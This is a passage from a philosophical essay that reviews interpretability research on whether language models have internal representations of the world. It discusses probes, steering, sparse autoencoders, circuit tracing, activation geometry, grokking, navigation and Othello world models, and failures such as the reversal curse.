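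So if a push along a probe's direction has little effect, we shouldn't conclude that the model ignores the information. We should compare any large effect with that of an equally disruptive push in a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison when they steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share they declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Equally disruptive random pushes raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Some of the steering's effect was therefore specific to its direction, but random pushes also made the models abandon some uncertain answers.

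Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, raise the more serious worry that a direction can work for both reading and steering and still have the wrong label. They studied directions that were supposed to represent correctness, social bias and safety. They propose that these directions instead track how probable the model's own answers are. They calculate an answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of every text that expresses it. If a model gives "It's 12" a probability of 0.3 and "The answer is twelve" 0.2, and no other text expresses the same answer, then 12 has a probability of 0.5.

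A good model usually gives the correct answer the highest probability, so ordinary tests can't show whether its activations represent correctness or probability. Yu and colleagues chose questions that could distinguish the two. In one model, they added the same vector on every question. They had built it to favour correct answers, but it favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to detect which was more probable. These probes could still pick out correct answers on new questions.

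The same problem arose with Othello's black and white discs, but more is at stake here. The intervention shows that something in the activations affects the output, but not whether it represents correctness. A good test needs cases in which the rival interpretations predict different results. The problem is worst for broad labels such as "correct" or "safe", because an edit can only make the output more or less like what the label suggests. If an edit is supposed to replace a spider with an ant, we can predict its effect much more specifically.

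### Finding features without choosing them first

A different approach is to let an algorithm look for structure in the activations without telling it what to find. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here the **d**'s are the directions, which researchers call features, and the *f*'s measure how active each feature is. For any text, nearly all the *f*'s are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model from Anthropic, they found thousands of interpretable features, including ones for particular people and places, errors in computer code and deceptive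 behaviour. Many responded to the same thing in several languages, or in both text and images.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that autoencoders partly address the worry about probes, because the features come from the model's own activations rather than from an outside classifier. This reduces the risk of projecting our preconceptions onto the model, though people still name the features. Abdelwahab and colleagues add that researchers can't choose in advance which concepts an autoencoder will find, and that it may not separate them cleanly.

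A feature can also be active without affecting the answer. In an informal research update in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that were both active when they asked a model the colour of grass. Both features responded to texts about the colour green and made words like "green" more probable. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

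The two features had different effects because the one that mattered was linked, in later layers, to naming colours, and the other mostly to the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. When Goel and colleagues asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this other feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The model therefore uses both features, but for different tasks.

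They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which one in each group would affect the answer. A score of 0 meant that the model always ranked the right feature first, 1 meant that it always ranked it last, and random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw information about each feature's connections. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score was close to chance, which suggests that we can't tell what a feature does just from what activates it.

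An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein report that oracles can answer questions far from those in their training, and can detect bad behaviour that further training has introduced into a model. They treat oracles, like sparse autoencoders, as a partial answer to the worry about probes. That seems too generous to oracles, because an oracle has much more knowledge and capacity than a linear probe and so is better able to infer an answer from indirect traces. If an oracle correctly reports that a model is processing a text about Peru, the activations must contain some clue to that, but the oracle may have drawn the conclusion itself.

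### Following a computation through the model

Circuit tracing aims to show how features work together. For a particular prompt, researchers draw a graph whose points are features and whose links show how strongly each feature affects those in later layers and, eventually, the predicted token. They can check the graph by suppressing or activating features. Goldstein and Levinstein describe results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released Anthropic model. It answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts, and it chose rhyming words before writing the lines that ended with them. The same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate mechanisms put the result into the right language.

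These graphs are incomplete. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Each prompt also took a few hours of human effort, which makes it hard to know how typical the published examples are.

A newer method can test individual steps of reasoning on many prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations for each token in a model's vocabulary. They measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The "spider" direction, for example, is the one that on average most increases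 the model's tendency to write "spider".

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. For example, 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would become 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

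The researchers repeated this exchange with 50 prompts that needed an unstated middle step. It made the predicted new answer the most probable one in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that only disrupted the model would seldom produce the specific answer that fits an ant. The researchers also considered whether the "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8". If so, exchanging the animals should have taken effect at the same depth in the model as exchanging the answers, but it took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

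This is better evidence than a successful probe and a successful edit in separate experiments, because the same state carries the information that the animal is a spider and affects the output as that information should. At least in these cases, language models in public use meet the first two conditions together, with the same content.

The experiments also help explain why probes can mislead. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues used a more traditional method to find the middle step, averaging the activations over many prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part made up of their word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically explained only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped it from affecting the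 word directions. Most of the information a probe can read about the middle step may therefore play little part in producing the answer.

The word directions also affected output in other languages. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the direction for the English word "big" was active in its middle layers. When the experimenters swapped the "big" direction for the "long" direction, the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". This is consistent with results from circuit tracing, a different method, in the older Haiku model.

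If these states are robust representations, the same edit should work whatever the task. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each time the answer changed to the one for China. They then tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The edit worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly active, so the model may have been using some other state. This is a decent result for a single edit, but it is far from showing that every concept has one representation that the model uses for every task.

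Neel Nanda, who led the second Othello study and now leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings in a model with public weights. His replication appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses to the study. The method is limited to finding concepts that correspond to a single token.

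Gurnee and colleagues tested a model on passages in one language, such as Spanish, that never named the language. The "Spanish" direction was active whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

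The model needs information about the language to continue writing in Spanish. Changing the "Spanish" direction didn't affect this, so some other state must supply the information for that task. Mallory's suggestion that one network may contain several vehicles of representation seems right here. The "Spanish" direction is robust across different questions about the language, but not across all the tasks that depend on knowing the language. An experimenter who tested only whether the model could continue the passage would have concluded that the direction had no effect, while one who tested only the questions might have thought it controlled all of the model's Spanish.

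## Do internal states mirror the structure of what they are about?

Suppose a map shows three towns as dots. The dots are 2, 3 and 4 cm apart, and the towns are 20, 30 and 40 km apart. A dot looks nothing like a town, but we can pair the dots with the towns so that the distances are proportional. Mathematicians call a pairing that preserves relations an isomorphism. The structural condition requires a similar pairing between internal states and what they represent.

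A list of activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. We can therefore measure the distances between a model's points for "red", "orange" and "blue", and compare them with how different the colours look. Yetman counts a match between these distances and differences as one way of carrying information, alongside causal correlation, such as that between smoke and fire. Only a set of states can match in this way, because a single point has no distances to compare.

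### Colours and directions

Goldstein and Levinstein support the structural condition mainly with early studies of colour and direction. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model from 2020. They gave it examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, so that (255, 0, 0) is red. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name other colours, such as navy blue, from their codes.

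GPT-3 might have memorised the codes, because tables of them are common on the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole space of 367 colours, so that each name went with a wrong code but the relations between colours stayed the same. Similarly, a person who is told that east is "north" could work out that "south" must be west. In a final version of the test, Patel and Pavlick paired names and codes at random, which destroyed the relations.

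They ran the same tests with compass directions and with words such as "left" and "top", marking the position with a single 1 in a small grid of 0s. The table shows how often one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was correct on questions about untaught concepts.

| Concepts | True pairings | Rotated or swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
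| Spatial words | 64% | 65% | 21% |

Rotation made almost no difference, so memorised codes can't explain the results. GPT-3 must have learned something about how the concepts relate to each other. Its grasp of colour was still rough, especially as the scoring was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". When only the most probable answer counted, the colour scores were 23%, 21% and 11%. The experiment tested only GPT-3's answers, so it doesn't show which activations, if any, had the structure.

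Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, did look inside models, though small and now old ones: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took 18 common colour terms and compared how similar each pair was in the activations with how similar the colours look to people. Their score was Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

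if there are no ties. *C* is the number of comparisons that two rankings order the same way, and *D* is the number they order differently.

When the terms appeared in matched sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the two rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. But fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, and counting which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that models may meet a condition on rich colour representation, which seems generous given these scores.

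### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a closer match in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes on new places with

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (total variation in the true values)

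so 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives about 0. In the largest model, *R*² was 0.911 for places around the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City. Probes could also read off when historical figures died (0.835) and when songs, films and books came out (0.885).

A good probe score doesn't prove that the activations are arranged like a map. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, all at right angles to one another. France would then be no closer to Spain than to Japan. But a probe could learn from its training labels to predict a latitude of 46 degrees north for the French direction, 40 for the Spanish and 36 for the Japanese. Its predictions would look like a rough map, but the probe would have learned the geography from the labels.

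Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probes. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average in the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without places from the same country. The probes tended to put left-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents positions, because features for larger regions could have a similar effect. Leaving out a whole century raised the error for dates much less, from 0.115 to 0.119.

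Fixing the activity of a single neuron that tracked release dates in a smaller Llama-2 model changed the decade that the model predicted for well-known works. At least one part of the model's internal timeline therefore affected its output.

A more recent experiment avoids the problem of the probe supplying the map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. The models saw the cities' code names and the answers, but never the coordinates. For a model trained on seven kinds of problem, Park plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. The plot showed a recognisable map of the world, although this method uses no information about where the cities are.

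Models that were each trained on a single kind of problem arranged the same cities very differently. For example, distance problems produced threads, and compass problems produced separate clusters. Park could still read coordinates from most of these models with a linear probe, so a probe can succeed on several different geometries.

Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic to the model with the world map. Training on angle problems about the new cities let the model use them in other kinds of problem too, but training on distance problems let it use them only for distances. If the model had placed each new city on one shared map, either kind of training should have been enough for it to use the cities in other problems. A model can therefore have a map-like arrangement that is not robust across tasks.

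### How probabilities can form a shape

Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study in which theory predicted the shape of the activations in advance. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small models on symbols from hidden processes. A hidden process moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. One simple example cycles through three states:

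- In S₀ it emits 0 and moves to S₁.
- In S₁ it emits 1 and moves to Sᵣ.
- In Sᵣ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀.

An ideal observer knows these rules but has to work out the current state from the symbols. Before seeing any, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, the process can't have been in S₀. It was either in S₁ and moved to Sᵣ, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or in Sᵣ and moved to S₀, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These add up to 1/2, the total probability of seeing a 1. Dividing each by 1/2 gives the new probabilities: 1/3 for S₀, 0 for S₁ and 2/3 for Sᵣ. If the next symbol is also 1, the process must have been in Sᵣ, so it is now certainly in S₀.

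The general rule is

*P*′(*j*) = [ ∑ *P*(*i*) · *T*ₓ(*i*,*j*) ] / *P*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every state *i* the process might have been in, *T*ₓ(*i*,*j*) is the probability that state *i* emits symbol *x* and leads to state *j*, and *P*(*x*) is the total probability of seeing *x*.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. The centre stands for complete uncertainty between the states, and each corner for certainty about one of them. For another process with three hidden states, plotting the observer's probabilities after every possible string of symbols produces a fractal, a shape that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales.

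Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer model to predict the next symbol from that process. They then fitted a linear map from its 64 activations at each position to the ideal observer's three probabilities. The same fractal appeared, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which strings, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

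The shape can also contain more information than the model needs to predict the next symbol. In a process with five hidden states, the ideal observer can have 36 different sets of probabilities for which state the process is in, and many of these sets give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the model's states closely matched distances between these sets (*R*² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The extra information is useful for predicting later symbols.

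Goldstein and Levinstein interpret these activations as, in effect, the model's degrees of confidence about the hidden state. Shai and colleagues make a good case that training on prediction can produce this structure, but they didn't edit the activations to test whether the model uses it, and their processes had only three to five hidden states. As they point out, a full set of probabilities for natural language would not fit into a model's activations, so a large model would have to compress it.

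### Does the structure come from word statistics?

Many language models represent the months of the year in a circle, with December next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that such shapes can arise from which words tend to occur together. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together, adjusted for how common each is, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year.

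A simplified version shows why this produces a circle. Give each month an angle θ, 30 degrees after the one before, and let the strength of association between months *i* and *j* be cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). It is 0.87 for neighbouring months and −1 for months half a year apart. By a standard identity,

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

Simple word-embedding systems choose a list of numbers for each word so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results roughly gives the association between the words. Suppose each word has an angle θ, and the association between two words is the cosine of the difference between their angles. Then the lists (cos θ, sin θ), which are points on a circle, give the association exactly, because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b. Karkada and colleagues prove a more general result and derive similar shapes for historical years. They found the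 predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

The months still formed a circle in the word embeddings even after every co-occurrence of one month with another was removed. Their associations with the many other words that are seasonal were enough to put them in order. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August".

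Goldstein and Levinstein say that the clear organisation of places and events in Llama-2 suggests something beyond "mere statistical associations". Karkada and colleagues' result undermines that inference, because statistical associations can produce this kind of organisation by themselves. But the structure could still be about more than words. The circle in the statistics, for example, comes from the cycle of the seasons. Similarly, a map drawn from travellers' reports of journey times gets its structure from the reports, and it can still be a map of the country.

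### Structure that a model doesn't use

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, has a circle of months but doesn't answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round it, as we might expect. Instead, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an earlier network, trained only on clock-style addition, that did do its sums on a circle.

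Copying activations between prompts showed this. Copying the relevant part from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem usually made the model give the sum used to work out the month, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and never made it name a month. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". The sum was present at layer 18, but probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25.

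The circular arrangement of months matches the structure of the year, but the model doesn't rely on it for this calculation. A match counts only if the system's success depends on it, and most of the studies above don't show that it does.

A model might also lack a unified structure even when its answers are perfect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Its neurons mostly produced symmetrical patterns, and changing certain single weights could alter the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. The other learned to copy the picture by gradient descent. Its internal patterns were an irregular patchwork, and changing its weights distorted the skull.

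Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled, and they suspect that large language models have it too. Their evidence is mostly indirect. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Feucht and colleagues found evidence against this for addition in a newer model, where 28 neurons at layer 18 help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Models seem to have unified representations of some things but not others. The "Spanish" direction, for example, controlled the model's answers about a passage's language but not the language in which it continued the passage.

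### Why structure can't settle what a state is about

Suppose a model has a perfect circle of twelve points and uses it. The circle matches the months, but it also matches the hours on a clock face and the twelve semitones of an octave. Even if we know the points stand for months, we can't tell from the distances between them which one is January. We can turn the circle to any of twelve positions and flip it over, so there are 24 ways to assign the months without changing any distance.

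Patel and Pavlick's experiment illustrates the same point. GPT-3 fitted its colour concepts to the rotated codes about as well as to the real ones. This is good evidence that the model had learned the relations between colours, but it also shows that those relations can be mapped onto different things.

Adding more relations rules out many alternatives. If one point on the circle is close to "ski" and the opposite point is close to "beach", the circle probably isn't about semitones, and we can tell winter from summer. But relations learned from text match patterns in how people use words as well as patterns in the world. However many of these relations we add, we can't determine from structure alone whether the model represents the seasons or the way people write about them. Yetman, who argues that language models do have representations, deliberately leaves open whether they represent only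 features of text or the wider world too.

Hidden processes raise a similar difficulty because, as Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many of them can generate the same data. For example, a random string of 0s and 1s could come from one fair coin or from two fair coins tossed in turn. A model doesn't need to distinguish these possibilities to predict the string, so its activations may match the simplest process that explains the data rather than the one that produced it.

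Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone can leave open what a state refers to, so they would combine it with other conditions. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, instead deny that meaning needs reference. They argue that it comes from conceptual role, which depends on how internal states relate to each other. On this view, a model's concept of January could be meaningful because of its links to winter, December and the new year. But this won't help Goldstein and Levinstein much, since they claim that activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false of them.

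Once something else has fixed what a few states represent, structure can still settle much of what the others represent. If we identify three towns on an unlabelled map, we can usually work out the rest. Patel and Pavlick did something similar with GPT-3 by giving it examples of some directions and asking about others. We still need to explain how any of a model's states could be tied to the world when nobody supplies the examples.

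## Could memorised text and shallow rules explain the behaviour instead?

Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. A model might answer a question well because its training text contained the answer, or one very like it. On this explanation, the model stores text along with some crude rules for adapting it, and does not need to represent cats, dates or board positions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether this counts against representation depends on what representation requires. Memorised text can carry plenty of information about the world. But if representations also have to combine in sensible reasoning, a system that had only memorised text might not have any.

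### Look-up tables and approximate retrieval

The simplest version of this explanation is Ned Block's machine, which finds every reply in a huge table. Yetman compares such a system to a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Language models do store some passages word for word, especially when the model is large and the passage is common. But they can't store all their training text. K2-Horizon's largest model, for example, trained on about 40 tokens per weight. Exact look-up also doesn't explain Othello-GPT's legal moves after an opening withheld from its training, or GPT-3's success with rotated colours.

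Other sceptics propose that models retrieve approximate matches. Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English into French. It stores "cat" under the letter pairs *ca* and *at*, with the translation "chat", and "kitten" under *ki*, *it*, *tt*, *te* and *en*, with the translation "chaton". The program has no entry for "kitty", but it outputs "chaton" because "kitty" shares three pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that approximate retrieval still uses representations, because the program compares the new word with stored representations of letter pairs.

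That reply shows only that the program represents spelling. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *en*), so the program would translate it as "chaton" too. A sceptic can therefore agree that language models have representations and still maintain that they all track only surface features that usually go with the right answer.

The writer Ted Chiang has compared language models to a "blurry JPEG" of the web, a compressed copy that loses detail. The comparison has some merit, because predicting text well and compressing it well are closely related. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token with probability *p*, which is the usual training error in different units, so training a model to predict text also shortens the code for that text. Yetman answers that compression may be how models come to have representations. A rule for multiplying takes up less room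 than a large enough table of products, so pressure to save space can favour the rule.

Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who says that models interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases similar enough to their training examples and fail where there are few similar examples. Interpolation can produce new sentences and correct answers to new questions, so novelty alone doesn't refute this explanation. It is also hard to test without an independent measure of similarity. "What is 13 × 12?" looks much like "What is 12 × 12?", but a system needs more than the answer to 12 × 12 to work out 13 × 12.

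### A network that stopped memorising

In at least one case, researchers have watched a network go from memorising answers to calculating them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37.

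There are only 12,769 such sums. At first the network memorised the ones in its training data, so it got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became accurate on the rest too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's new method from its weights and activations. It turns each number *a* into an angle, θₐ = 360° × *k* × *a*/113, where *k* is a whole number. It then combines the angles of the two numbers using standard identities such as

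cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

and scores each possible answer *c* by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c). The right answer scores 1. With *k* = 1, however, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, which is almost as good. The network solves this by using several values of *k* at once. If it also used *k* = 40, for example, those neighbouring answers would score −0.61 on the second circle, giving them a total of 0.39 against 2 for the right answer.

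The change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the circular method, and finally removed what it had memorised. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, accuracy on new sums jumped only in the last phase because the memorised answers had been interfering with the circular method. Testing only the network's answers in the middle phase would have missed the method forming inside it.

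Goldstein and Levinstein cite this as evidence that language models don't simply rely on shallow rules. The result shows that training can replace a memorised table with a general method. But a tiny network trained on the same sums thousands of times is a poor guide to how often this happens in a model trained on trillions of words. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for modular addition, different training settings lead networks to learn different circuits.

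A network's general method can look messy when researchers analyse it with an unsuitable tool. Earlier analyses suggested that networks use a messier method for modular multiplication than for modular addition, one involving every frequency *k*. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that it looked this way because the analysts used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals a simple pattern, in which the network treats numbers as powers of the same base and adds the exponents. For instance, if we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

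### Good directions from a bad map

Other experiments have found models that perform very well without a coherent picture of their subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for trips between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" and "east", but no map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and the first model found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

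Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a good internal map, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, without any information about the board.

They therefore looked further ahead. If two routes toward the same destination have reached the same intersection, the legal ways to continue are identical, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. They also replaced some of the models' chosen turns with random legal ones to test how the models handled detours.

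| Training routes | Probe identifies the intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 5% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 97% |

A probe could usually recover the current intersection from the first two models' activations, but their predictions also depended on the route taken there, which wouldn't happen if the models represented location robustly. Their performance collapsed under detours, which shows that this dependence mattered in practice.

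The random-walk model is a harder case. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random slips alone don't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map. Yet the model handled detours on half its turns almost perfectly. Their test of continuations is strict. It counts any turn to which the model gives more than a 1% probability, so a model can fail it often and still navigate very well.

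The training data made a similar difference in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on tests of this kind, while the one trained on championship games did badly and couldn't handle unexpected moves. Experts avoid most legal moves, and shortest routes leave out most streets, so both kinds of data lack much of what a model would need to learn the full rules of the game or the full street map. Whether a model trained to predict develops a coherent world model depends on whether its training examples make one useful.

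*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes testing how a model learns something new by adapting it to many small artificial datasets and examining how it extends each one. If a model trained on planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics, its extensions should tend to obey Newton's laws. Park's experiment with imaginary cities was a related test, with mixed results.

### Does a bag of rules leave out the world?

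Goldstein and Levinstein cite work suggesting that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to work out legal moves from the board. One rule might make F4 legal if D4 holds one of the player's discs, E4 holds an opposing disc and F4 is empty. Another would cover the same pattern one row down. A person would instead apply a single principle to every line on the board.

These rules depend on a representation of the board, because they take the contents of squares as their input. They also explain why editing one square of the internal board changes the right predictions. So the account is evidence against a simple, general procedure for choosing moves, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for an internal board. A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* commented that many local rules may be close to the best this type of network can do. A person can apply the same principle to one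 line after another, whereas each layer of the network has to process the whole board in a single pass.

Language models do sometimes rely on shallow rules. Yetman describes how BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether the second used only words from the first. By that rule, "The dog was chased by the cat" implies "The dog chased the cat". The rule worked on common tests but failed on sentences chosen to expose it. BERT could have represented word overlap, but it would be a mistake to say that it represented whether one sentence follows from another.

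Different training can lead a model away from a shallow rule. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses networks that learned to turn statements into questions. Earlier networks learned linear rules, like moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, which turns "The dog that has barked is asleep" into "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" Later models, trained on the same data with a more realistic objective, learned to follow the structure of the sentence instead.

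Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, where results are negative, models may have representations that are "extremely complex and context-sensitive". This would protect their claim that models represent the world, but weaken their claim that the representations are robust. If a model's state for an intersection plays a different role depending on the route taken there, it can still carry information about the intersection, but it doesn't represent the intersection in a stable way.

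### What do the failures show?

The reversal curse occurs when a model learns a fact in one direction but not the other. Suppose a model's training text includes "The mayor of Alderby is Ana Ruiz". Training makes "Ana Ruiz" more probable after "The mayor of Alderby is", but doesn't directly make "the mayor of Alderby" more probable after "Ana Ruiz is". Someone who understood the sentence could normally say both who the mayor of Alderby is and what office Ana Ruiz holds. The curse therefore suggests that the weights can store something closer to a one-way association than to a belief about who is mayor. It is less of a problem for activations, because attention can draw on both names when the sentence is in the prompt. People have one-way memories too. Most of us can say the alphabet far more easily forwards than backwards, even though we know which letter comes before Q.

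Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this way of arguing the robustness strategy. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on every kind of task that requires only that ability. If it fails on some of them, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes. They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor might reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers.

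Grzankowski and colleagues accept the strategy in principle but think it proves less than sceptics suppose, because a failure can have other causes. For example, models used to miscount the *r*'s in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the mistake is more like a problem with eyesight than one with counting. Models also gave the stock answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon who can't operate on a boy is his mother, even when the riddle had been changed to say that his mother was dead. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

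The comparison with people works best for isolated mistakes. It doesn't work as a defence of the two Manhattan models trained on shortest routes, which failed once detours became common. Blaming a hidden obstacle is convincing only if we can test for it, because otherwise we could excuse any failure that way. If tokens cause the strawberry mistake, for example, the model should count correctly when we put spaces between the letters.

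Many of the best-known failures also come from older models. GPT-4 solved all of Vafa and colleagues' simple seating puzzles, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models they tested did so 53% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that GPT-4o and similar models failed on simple variants of Cheryl's birthday, a puzzle about what two people can work out from each other's statements. These results show that a model can give good answers and still be incoherent, but they come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show what current models are unable to do.

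Futrell and Mahowald retried a more recent prompt from critics. It defined an invented word, "glart", and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added a sensible warning about how the verb might work. Futrell and Mahowald don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts, and that caution also applies to prompts that models get wrong.

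### When does another explanation replace a mental one?

Another way to argue against mental explanations is to explain the behaviour by its causes, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the etiological strategy. Some of these arguments try to show that we don't need the mental explanation because a model's training or workings already account for what it does. Others try to show that a model's history or workings rule the mental state out, for instance because the model never learned language by communicating with anyone.

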